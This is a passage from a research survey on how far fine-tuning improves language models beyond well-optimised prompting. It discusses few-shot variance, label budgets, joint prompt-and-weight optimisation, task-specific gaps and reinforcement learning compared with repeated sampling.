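A comparison with equal data is still unfair if the prompt presents the examples badly. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B had a macro F1 of 0.91 with no examples, 0.64 with two and 0.79 with five. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with none to 0.87 with two, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Gemini Flash Lite's score varied by only 0.04. A researcher who tested only a two-shot prompt would have overstated the gap between fine-tuning and prompting for the 70B model by 0.27.

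Part of the variation came from the scoring program, which originally missed some topics when the model answered in a full sentence. Correcting it raised one of Llama 3.3 70B's scores by 206%. A fine-tuned model learns to answer in the expected form, so a strict program penalises the prompted model more. The figures above use the corrected program.

Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples for each prompt length, so their results do not separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of which examples were chosen. Newer models can also get worse with correct examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5 2B scored 58.2 with no examples and no more than 39.2 in any of five conditions with examples. The larger Qwen3.5 27B improved in all five.

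The order of the examples also affects accuracy. Dwivedi and Soni cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the examples changed accuracy by up to 30%. Bertsch and colleagues found that random shuffling matters less in longer prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But grouping the examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 examples.

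Calibration corrects for a model's general bias toward certain answers. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 when the question is blank. On a real question it gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, so it would ordinarily answer "yes". Dividing each probability by its value for the blank question gives 0.86 for "yes" and 1.33 for "no", so the calibrated answer is "no". Mosbach and colleagues did not use calibration, but they expect such techniques to help fine-tuned models too.

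### The labels that go into choosing a prompt

Because wording affects scores so much, researchers try several prompts and keep the one that scores best on a set of labelled questions. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argues that these labels are part of the method's training data. A five-example prompt chosen by its score on 500 labelled questions has used 505 labels, so the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned with access to all 505, not just the five in the prompt.

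To see how much the hidden labels contribute, they tried to choose prompts without them, using only five labelled examples. The task was to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and about 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. They tested each prompt on one example while showing the model the other four, and repeated this for all five. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, recovering only 20 to 40% of the difference between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, this method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

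Some of those 5 to 7 points may be luck, since the highest of a dozen measured scores tends to be an overestimate. Still, several prompting results depend on more labelled examples than appear in the prompt. GEPA uses the labels in its validation set to test candidate prompts. A prompt that retrieves the most similar examples for each question, as Medprompt does, draws on the whole collection it searches. In the many-shot experiments on banking queries, retrieval raised one Llama 2 model's best score from 88% to 94%, but it searched about 10,000 labelled queries.

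Fine-tuning also needs labelled examples beyond the ones it trains on, because choosing a learning rate or a checkpoint takes labels. Perez and colleagues found that one few-shot training method scored 2 to 10% lower when it had to choose its settings without extra data. Mosbach and colleagues showed that 50 labelled HANS questions were enough to identify a good checkpoint, but that is about three times the 16 examples in their main experiment.

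### What has to be equal

A matched comparison uses the same model and the same pool of labels for both methods, counting every label used for training, for the prompt and for choosing between versions. Both methods should also get a similar amount of searching for the best version. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* tried three learning rates and five lengths of training, or 15 combinations, so comparing the best of those with a single hand-written prompt would favour fine-tuning. In the invented-language study, fine-tuning could use the best of up to 50 passes through the data, while prompting had five settings for how often to repeat the examples.

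Computing cost is harder to equalise, because fine-tuning costs more before the first question and prompting costs more on every question after that. By the standard estimate that Liu and colleagues use, a model such as GPT-3 with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to read a token and 6*N* to train on one. Suppose the examples contain *T* tokens and training makes *E* passes through them. Then

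cost of training ≈ 6*N* × *T* × *E*

extra cost of each prompted question ≈ 2*N* × *T*

Training therefore takes as much compute as answering 3*E* questions with the examples in the prompt, regardless of the number of examples. With the 40 passes in the OPT experiments, that is 120 questions. Prompting takes much less compute if the system stores its work on the examples and reuses it for later questions, so it would take many more questions to match the compute used in training. Each new question still has to draw on a long stored text, which is why Bertsch and colleagues think training on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when minimizing the compute per question matters most.

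Both models must also get the same number of attempts at each question. If the prompted model's score comes from a vote over five answers and the fine-tuned model's comes from a single answer, part of the measured difference will be due to voting.

Fine-tuning and prompting can use the same labelled examples in different ways. Someone with 5,000 examples could train on 4,500 and use 500 to choose a checkpoint, or put 500 in a prompt and use the other 4,500 to find the best wording, examples and order. Most experiments that give both methods the same examples have varied only the number of examples in the prompt, so they haven't tested much of what the labels could do to improve prompting.

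## What fine-tuning adds to an optimised prompt

The fine-tuning gap is the difference in score between a trained model and a prompted one, but people can also optimise the prompt and train the weights of the same model. If training raises the score of a model that already has the best prompt anyone can find, even best-effort prompting understates what the model can reach. If it doesn't, the two methods produce the same gains, and the cheaper one is enough.

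### Alternating between the prompt and the weights

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, combined GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. GEPA searches for a set of good prompts for the current model, the model trains for six steps on attempts made with those prompts, and GEPA then searches again using the updated model. On HoVer-hard, the model reads a claim and a summary of a first Wikipedia search, then writes a follow-up query to find the missing information. On CodeIO, it predicts the output of a Python function. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out problems.

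| Task | Baseline | Prompt only | Training only | Prompt optimised once, then training | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 22.9 |
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.7 |

Adding training to an optimised prompt raised scores by 9.2 points on HoVer-hard and 11.3 on CodeIO. But optimising the prompt once before training didn't improve on training alone, since runs that began with a plain prompt ended at about the same level. Apparently the model had learned in training whatever the optimised prompt would have added. Only alternating between prompt optimisation and training beat training alone, by 3.2 points on HoVer-hard and 2.3 on CodeIO.

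Alternating also involves much more prompt search, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. When the team gave GEPA as large a budget before training on HoVer-hard as the alternating method used over 300 steps, the model scored 18.5% after 300 steps of training, compared with 18.7% with the ordinary budget. The timing of the search seems to matter more than the amount. When GEPA ran every 48 steps instead of every six, the alternating method's score fell from 22.9% to 20.4%. GEPA's prompts are largely lists of warnings about recent mistakes, such as an instruction on CodeIO never to make up placeholder numbers. They may therefore go out of date as training changes the model's mistakes.

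The benefit of alternating is less certain than the benefit of training. The HoVer-hard scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which inflates them. A curve fitted to the training-only run levels off at 17.3%, well below the 19.7% in the table. When the experiment was repeated with the larger Qwen3 32B, alternating had a smaller lead, scoring 22.3% at its best checkpoint against 21.0% for training alone. The benefit also depends on the settings. With GEPA's original settings, alternating scored 39.9% on CodeIO after 500 steps, about the same as the 39.7% for training alone. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the new prompts, so some of the knowledge in them may come from GPT-5.2 rather than Qwen.

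### How the weights and the prompt adapt to each other

Tiwari and colleagues then separated the trained weights from their prompts and tested different pairings on 221 HoVer-hard problems, with eight answers to each.

| Weights | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without prompt search | Original | 16.4 |
| Trained without prompt search | Optimised after training | 19.3 |
| Trained by alternating | Original | 11.6 |
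| Trained by alternating | Optimised for the untrained model | 17.9 |
| Trained by alternating | The one they trained with | 21.2 |

With the original prompt, weights from the alternating method scored lower than weights from ordinary training. The gap was larger on CodeIO, at 25.1% against 38.1%, though the alternating weights reached 43.1% with their own prompt. The prompt's advice is always available during alternating training, so the model learns to depend on the prompt and there is little pressure to store the advice in the weights.

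A prompt optimised for the untrained model recovered most of the loss on HoVer-hard but fell 3.3 points short of the matching prompt. This is modest evidence that the model and prompt adapted to each other, since 3.3 points is about seven of 221 problems. The matched pair's lead over a model trained before its prompt was optimised is about four problems. The evidence from CodeIO is stronger, with the matched pair scoring 43.1% and ordinary training followed by prompt optimisation scoring 39.3%.

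Researchers should account for this dependence when measuring the fine-tuning gap. Testing the CodeIO model with a plain prompt would have understated its fine-tuned score by 18 points. The training prompt also matters for supervised fine-tuning. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* that poor training prompts could leave a fine-tuned model below an untrained one with an optimised prompt.

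In maths, almost all the gain came from training the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%. Tiwari and colleagues used a different base model for maths because Qwen3 8B already did too well, and they suspect the replacement was too poor at following instructions to benefit from better prompts.

### BetterTogether

The idea of combining the two methods goes back to *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024), which calls its approach BetterTogether. The model attempts training questions, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. The prompt optimiser uses some of these attempts as solved examples, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of them. No stronger model is involved. The table gives averages over Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where "both" means optimising the prompt, training, and optimising the prompt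 again.

| Task | Baseline | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 38.0 | 23.3 | 39.7 |
| GSM8K | 45.7 | 50.1 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Iris (without Llama 2) | 37.0 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 66.0 |

The results for Iris, a task of identifying a flower's species from its measurements, exclude Llama 2 because it produced too few correct answers to train on. Combining the two methods gave the best score for seven of the nine model-task pairs, but that count uses the best of three possible orders for each pair. With the order fixed as in the table, training added 1.7 points to an optimised prompt on HotpotQA and nothing on the other tasks.

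Those results are weak evidence about stronger training, because training alone barely helped in these experiments and lowered scores on Iris. Soylu and colleagues used only LoRA and at most 1,000 training questions, and they note that more powerful fine-tuning might remove the need for prompt optimisation.

### Calculating the overlap

A year later, in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) replaced that training with GRPO, adapted to systems that call a model several times with different prompts. They optimised the prompts with MIPROv2, then kept them fixed and trained the weights. In Banking77, the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. PAPILLON, also used in the GEPA experiments, is a system for protecting private details. In this version of HoVer, the system searches four times. Each score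 is an average over three runs.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Prompt only | Weights only | Both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Banking77 | Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | −2.9 |
| PAPILLON | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 5.1 |
| PAPILLON | Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 2.0 |
| HoVer | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | −4.2 |
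| HoVer | Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 8.2 |
| Average | | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 1.5 |

The last column shows how many points the two methods have in common. If prompting alone gains *a* points over the baseline, training alone gains *b* and the combination gains *c*, then

overlap = *a* + *b* − *c*

On HoVer with Qwen3 8B, *a* is 69.3 − 60.6 = 8.7, *b* is 71.0 − 60.6 = 10.4 and *c* is 71.5 − 60.6 = 10.9. The overlap is 8.7 + 10.4 − 10.9 = 8.2 points. Rearranging the formula gives what training adds to an optimised prompt:

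*c* − *a* = *b* − overlap

Here that is 10.4 − 8.2, or 2.2 points. Someone who compared training with the baseline prompt would have credited it with 10.4.

When the overlap is nearly as large as *b*, training mostly fixes failures that a better prompt also fixes, so best-effort prompting comes close to what the model can reach. When the overlap is near zero, the methods fix different failures and their gains add up, so a prompted score excludes almost everything that training could contribute. When the overlap is negative, each method works better if the other is also used.

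An example from Ziems and colleagues may help explain the large overlap on HoVer. For a claim about the actors in a web series, the baseline system searched with a full question and found none of the three relevant articles. With the optimised prompt, it searched with a short keyword query and found two. The trained model used a longer keyword query and found all three. Both methods had moved the model towards queries that suited the search engine.

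The negative overlap for Llama on the same task could arise because a better prompt gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from. Training added 0.7 points to the plain prompt's score and 4.9 to the optimised prompt's. Tiwari and colleagues saw a clearer case on an artificial task of finding paths through a graph, where the untrained model almost always failed. Training alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, while the alternating method began to improve after about 50.

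Each overlap includes the noise in all four scores used to calculate it. If the ranges that Ziems and colleagues report are standard deviations across their three runs, the standard error of the overlap on HoVer is about 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.7 for Llama. Qwen's overlap of 8.2 points would then be clearly above zero, while Llama's −4.2 could be due to chance.

A poor baseline also inflates the overlap. Lowering the baseline by ten points raises *a*, *b* and *c* by ten each, and therefore *a* + *b* − *c* by ten. On CosmosQA, a test of common sense, Bo and colleagues measured 36.8% for a bare Qwen2.5 7B, 84.8% with the best of four prompt optimisers, 87.9% with the best of four training methods, and 89.8% with BetterTogether. The overlap is 46.1 points, most of which probably reflects simple problems that almost any method would fix, such as the form of the answer. The gain from adding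 training to the optimised prompt, *c* − *a*, doesn't depend on the baseline. Here it is 5.0 points, or a third of the errors left by the optimised prompt.

By that measure, training raised scores in all six rows of the table from Ziems and colleagues, by 2.2 to 4.9 points and by 3.4 on average. Optimising the prompt before training was less reliable. It left Llama's result on Banking77 unchanged and lowered Qwen's on PAPILLON by 2.2 points.

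The 3.4-point gain is over a moderately good prompt, because MIPROv2 ran only 12 trials and GEPA has since done better. But the training could also be improved. A later version raised Qwen's HoVer score from 71.0 to 75.3 without any prompt optimisation. Training took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 chips, while the prompt search took 1.4 hours on one.

### A commercial model

Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* describes a rare test of both fine-tuning and prompt optimisation on a commercial model. The company applied supervised fine-tuning and GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to GPT-4.1, using part of its own benchmark, in which models extract structured records from business documents. Fine-tuning alone raised the score 1.9 points over the baseline, GEPA alone raised it 2.1, and GEPA on top of fine-tuning raised it 4.8.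 The combined gain was 2.7 points larger than the gain from GEPA alone and 0.8 points larger than the sum of the two separate gains.

An overlap that small is hard to tell from zero, so the safest reading is that the two gains roughly added up. Databricks helped to develop GEPA and sells automated prompt optimisation, which gives readers reason to be careful with its claim that GEPA matches or beats fine-tuning. That claim rests on a lead of 0.2 points. Its finding that fine-tuning still helps a model with an optimised prompt is less obviously in its commercial interest, although Databricks also sells training methods.

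The studies are also not fully independent, because some of them share authors. Omar Khattab, one of GEPA's developers, co-wrote the BetterTogether paper, the study by Ziems and colleagues and the Databricks article. Lakshya Agrawal, GEPA's lead author, worked on the studies by Ziems and by Tiwari.

### Tests by other groups

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, also found gains from combining prompt optimisation with training, using much larger models. They revised prompts throughout reinforcement learning. On a search task with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, prompt optimisation alone scored 34.0%, training alone 44.2% and both together 48.6%. Training added 14.6 points to an optimised prompt, though the test had only 64 problems. On three maths tests with the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-v3.1, the combination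 beat prompt optimisation alone by 6 to 13% in relative terms, or very roughly 3 to 6 points. Most of these results come from a single training run.

The gain also depends on what the search may change. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the whole harness, the program that handles a model's prompts, tools and number of turns. They used small Qwen3.5 models. Each score below is the best a method reached on the test questions during its run, which inflates every score somewhat.

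| Task | Harness only | Weights only | Prompts and weights | Harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need a search | 38.3 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Competition maths | 0.4 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |

On the search questions, rewriting the harness and training the weights raised the score by the same amount. The new harness found a document containing the answer in 61% of attempts, up from 27%, largely by changing how the system searched. Training raised that rate only modestly, but it made the model better at picking out the answer once it had the right document. Because the two methods fixed different failures, combining them scored 10 points higher than either alone. When Kim and colleagues rewrote only the prompts instead of the whole harness, the combination did worse than training alone.

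The maths scores are a poor measure of what the model learns from training. At the start, 96% of its attempts reached the 8,192-token limit, usually before giving an answer, and training alone cut that share to 31%. Much of the gain came from learning to finish within the limit, and a higher limit might have achieved part of it without training.

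## Which tasks show a large gap and which show none

Fine-tuning adds most when the right answer depends on a convention the model can't infer, such as where one category ends and the next begins, how common each category is, or how much text to copy. It should add less when the answer follows from facts and reasoning the model already has. Several comparisons from 2026 found large gaps on tasks that rely heavily on such conventions, but most used simple prompts and so probably overstate the gain over best-effort prompting.

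### Where one category ends and the next begins

*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests suicide-risk assessment on 13,312 excerpts from public Chinese group chats on Telegram. A model has to sort each excerpt into one of six categories, from no risk to encouraging someone else's suicide. Single words can mislead. For example, psychologists rated one person who talked about dying as low risk because the rest of the chat showed that the person had just lost a game. Some category boundaries are set by convention. For instance, the labelling instructions call for the most severe category when an excerpt fits several.

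The team tested seven open models with a zero-shot prompt and with a prompt containing three examples of each category, then fine-tuned the models and repeated both tests. The scores are macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column is each model's higher score after fine-tuning minus its higher score before.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned, zero-shot | Fine-tuned, few-shot | Gap |
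|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.3 | 32.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.2 | 56.3 | 88.2 | 83.2 | 31.9 |
| GLM4-Z1 9B | 58.4 | 65.8 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 21.1 |
| Phi-4 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2 | 62.5 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3 8B | 60.0 | 65.7 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 14.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score 59.4 points above its zero-shot score and 50.2 above its few-shot score. Models with higher prompted scores mostly gained less. Mistral Small gained almost nothing even though it started with the same score as Phi-4, so the training probably didn't suit it.

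Llama's low score comes mainly from categories it seldom used. With few-shot prompting, an average of 70% of the excerpts it put in each of the six categories belonged there, but it found an average of only 33% of the excerpts that belonged in each. A model gets figures like these if it puts most excerpts into one or two categories or often answers in a form the scoring program can't read. Training on labelled examples readily fixes both problems.

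A better prompt might have fixed some of them too. The paper describes labelling by psychology graduate students, but according to an appendix, the training labels came from a vote among 17 language models, with a majority of at least two to one required. One of those models, Qwen3 32B, agreed with the final label in 84 to 90% of cases, but its accuracy in the few-shot test was 63.4%. The comparison is rough, because Qwen's own vote counted towards each label and people may have labelled the test excerpts. Still, the labelling prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and stated the rule about severity, which may account for part of the difference.

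*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) tests a single decision, whether a user's question is ambiguous enough for an assistant to ask what the user means. For example, a question about "this credit card" is ambiguous if the conversation has covered two cards. A question about which of several products has the best battery life is clear, because the user wants all of them compared.

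Every model received written rules for deciding whether a question is ambiguous, but no solved examples. GPT-4o recognised 48% of the ambiguous questions and 92% of the clear ones that look ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, recognised 93% and 48% respectively. Compared with the dataset's labels, GPT-4o judged too many questions clear and GPT-5.6 Sol judged too many ambiguous. People agreed more often, with two authors disagreeing on only four of the 80 questions they labelled independently.

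After fine-tuning on 3,509 examples, the small IBM model Granite 4.1 3B rose from 64.8% to 96.6%, which removed 90% of its errors. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B rose from 74.4% to 90.1%. Some of this gain may come from clues in how the team built the dataset. Annotators wrote many of the ambiguous questions separately and added them to existing conversations, while most of the clear questions were already in the conversations. A trained model could learn to detect which questions had been added. Granite made no mistakes on the 196 test questions that came with retrieved documents, which would be surprising if it had learned only a subtle judgement about ambiguity.

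### How the metric can create or hide a gap

Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to grade essays by American school students. Experts had scored each of the 500 essays from 0 to 4 on six rubrics, such as how well the writer deals with counterarguments. The team trained the model on four rubrics and tested it on new essays using the other two. They did this three times, with a different pair of test rubrics each time.

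The baseline was the same model with a zero-shot prompt containing the essay and the full rubric. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 37.2% to 39.9%, a difference that could be chance on about 600 judgements. It also raised macro F1 from 0.222 to 0.353, which was statistically significant. The apparent benefit of fine-tuning therefore depends on the metric, with a gain of 2.7 points in accuracy and 13 points in macro F1.

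A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 essays deserve a 2, 20 deserve a 1 and 20 deserve a 3. A model that gives every essay a 2 has an accuracy of 60%. The F1 for each score is

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the score ÷ (times the model gave it + times it was right)

F1 is 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75, for the score of 2 and zero for the others, so macro F1 is 0.25. Suppose a trained model gets 40 of the 60 middle essays right and 11 of the 20 in each of the other groups. It gives ten of the remaining middle essays a 1 and ten a 3, and it gives a 2 to every essay it gets wrong in the other groups. It gets 20 fewer middle essays right but 22 more of the others, so accuracy rises only 2 points, to 62%, while macro F1 rises to 0.58.

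Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in their results. The prompted model gave most essays a few common scores, while the fine-tuned one used more of the scale. Their third measure, Krippendorff's α, rose from 0.251 to 0.346. It is defined as

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

and on an ordered scale it treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one. For a teacher who wants to find the weakest and strongest essays, α and macro F1 are more informative than accuracy, because a model that calls everything average would be useless.

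Even the 13-point gain is hard to credit to fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuned model wrote a justification before its score, while the prompted model gave only a score, so chain of thought may have contributed. A prompt could also tell the model how common each score is, or show it an essay at every level. The test rubrics never appeared in training, so the fine-tuned model can't have learned their particular boundaries. It presumably learned to use more of the scale, which may be easier to convey in a prompt.

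Some metrics also reward a model for matching a style. Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026), in *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, asked models what an app user was thinking, given a screenshot and a profile of the user. Another model measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the user's recorded thought. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 0.783, against 0.482 for GPT-5.5 and 0.459 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two larger models had bare zero-shot prompts that gave no indication of how terse the recorded thoughts were. One recorded thought was just "check cart". Because the comparison is between different models, the result is weak evidence about the size of the fine-tuning gap. Gemma 4 26B, fine-tuned on the same data with nearly the same settings as Qwen, scored only 0.441, which shows how much depends on the training run.

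### Copying out the right statements

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tried harder to get good results from prompting. In their task, a model reads two texts on the same subject, such as two news reports or two reviews of a paper, and copies out the statements that overlap, the ones that conflict, and the ones that appear in only one text. They refined their instructions on 60 pairs of texts, then compared fine-tuning with the best of a zero-shot, a few-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning because in the pilot it had produced very long answers that were no better. The table gives F1 for Qwen3 8B, counting a copied statement as correct if its wording is close enough to the official one.

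| What the model extracts | Best prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping statements | 40.7 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| Conflicting statements | 22.7 | 50.8 | 39.5 |
| Statements only in the first text | 63.7 | 79.3 | 74.6 |
| Statements only in the second text | 64.5 | 81.5 | 77.5 |

Qwen3 8B could already recognise most of these relations. When Hossain and Karmaker showed it one statement from each text, it scored 86.6 at judging whether the two overlapped and 75.1 at judging whether they conflicted. With a zero-shot prompt and the complete texts, it scored 40.7 for overlaps and 18.5 for conflicts. The training must therefore have helped mainly with finding the statements, pairing them up and deciding where each one begins and ends. Those boundaries are a convention, and in a sample of 300 mistakes by a larger model with prompting alone, 23% had the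 right content but the wrong boundaries or wording.

The models may have learned, in part, to imitate GPT-4.1 mini, which did much of the extraction for the official answers, although two other models helped check the pairs. Human reviewers agreed with 83 to 96% of a sample, depending on the category.

The full training set has 16,916 pairs of texts. Training on a tenth of them improved scores greatly. With a quarter, or about 4,200 pairs, the model scored 57.8 on overlaps and 47.9 on conflicts, in both cases 89% of the gain that the full set produced over the best prompt. A convention contains little information, so a model would plausibly learn it from few examples and gain little from more. Reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because its reward was a single score for the whole list and didn't show which statements were wrong.

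These gaps of 15 to 28 points are better evidence than the gains over zero-shot prompts alone, but a more extensive prompt search could shrink them. Chain of thought raised the larger Qwen3 32B's score on conflicts from 31.6 to 44.1. Nobody tried an optimiser such as GEPA or a system that lists the statements and then compares them.

### Questions that depend on knowledge

Exam questions depend less on hidden conventions. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, and the right one follows from facts that probably appeared in a large model's original training data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand other questions is unlikely to supply a fact the model lacks. This would explain why prompting did so well on medical questions, although those results compared different models. In a same-model comparison on the common-sense test CosmosQA, Bo and colleagues' best training method beat their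 best optimised prompt by only 3.1 points.

Multi-step search also shows no consistent gap with optimised prompts, probably because a prompt can describe how to write good queries. In the experiments described earlier, scores after training ranged from about 19 points below the best prompts to 10 points above them.

### Reinforcement learning against repeated sampling

In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning often raises scores substantially, but so does giving the original model many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

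Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate is 11% for the untrained model and 45% for the trained one. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten attempts at each problem, that chance averages 54% for the untrained model and 50% for the trained one. With 256, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

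Yue and colleagues found that trained models scored higher than untrained ones with one attempt at each problem, but that the untrained models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on all their benchmarks in mathematics, coding and problems with diagrams, including a difficult maths test where the trained model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. When the team ran the training themselves, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

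Most of these models had little practice at long reasoning before the training. One exception is DeepCoder 14B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning on programming problems to a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Its curves followed the same pattern on the coding test LiveCodeBench, where a model is unlikely to pass every check by guessing. So reinforcement learning can still improve a single attempt by a model that already reasons at length, but Yue and colleagues found no sign that it helped the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts.

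A pass@*k* score doesn't count as a prompted score when measuring the fine-tuning gap, because someone has to know which attempt was right. If an untrained model solves problem B in 2% of its attempts, the correct answer would usually lose a vote among all its answers. Repeated sampling could match pass@*k* only with a perfect checker. A programmer with thorough tests may come close to having one, but someone with an unsolved maths problem does not. Yue and colleagues chose pass@*k* to find the limits of what a model can do and didn't report scores from voting, so their results don't show whether voting over, say, 32 answers from the untrained model would beat one answer from the trained model.

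The lead at one attempt also comes from a weak comparison. Yue and colleagues deliberately left solved examples out of all their prompts, even though the untrained maths models often gave badly formatted or meaningless answers without them. Reinforcement learning probably raised scores at one attempt partly by teaching the models to give coherent, properly formatted answers, which a few examples in the prompt might also have done.

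### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@*k* rewards lucky answers. On AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

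The researchers therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its final answer and its reasoning were right. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some verdicts by hand. When only the final answer counted, the untrained Qwen2.5 32B again caught up with its trained version. When the reasoning counted too, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the training data for Qwen2.5 32B ended, so the untrained model can't have memorised them.

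Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and *β* the chance that unsound reasoning does. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*. Compared with that average,

sound attempts score (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) higher

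unsound attempts score *p*(*α* − *β*) lower

If *p* is 0.3, *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.2, sound attempts score 0.49 above the average and unsound ones 0.21 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails if *β* exceeds *α*, which can happen when the model uses a flawed method that happens to produce right answers. Even after long training, a substantial share of the right answers to easy training problems still came from flawed reasoning.

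The reply weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion for hard competition problems but doesn't overturn it everywhere. The trained model's advantage was much less apparent on two easier maths tests, since the untrained model quickly found sound solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the model had trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers. Yue and colleagues had also checked solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems that their untrained model solved, so luck explains little of that result. In coding, Wen and colleagues cite work by Yang Chen and others in which a trained model kept its lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, unlike what Yue and colleagues saw with DeepCoder.

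Whether training lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't may depend on the problems and the kind of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning needs some added structure to learn from problems the model never solves. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions avoids this difficulty because the stronger model supplies the successful attempts. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the same model without that training at every number of attempts.

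### The gap by kind of task

The table lists the fine-tuning gap for each kind of task where someone has measured it on the same model. An asterisk marks every row that uses a zero-shot baseline. The last column rates the evidence for how fine-tuning compares with best-effort prompting. In most rows, best-effort prompting would make the gap smaller than the figure shown.

| Kind of task | Typical gap | Prompted baseline | Confidence |
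|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-risk categories | 20 points of macro F1, ranging from 2 to 50 | Better of zero-shot and 18 examples | Medium |
| Deciding when to ask for clarification* | 16 to 32 points of accuracy | Zero-shot with written rules | Medium |
| Legal annotation* | 28 points of accuracy | Zero-shot with task description and chain of thought | Medium |
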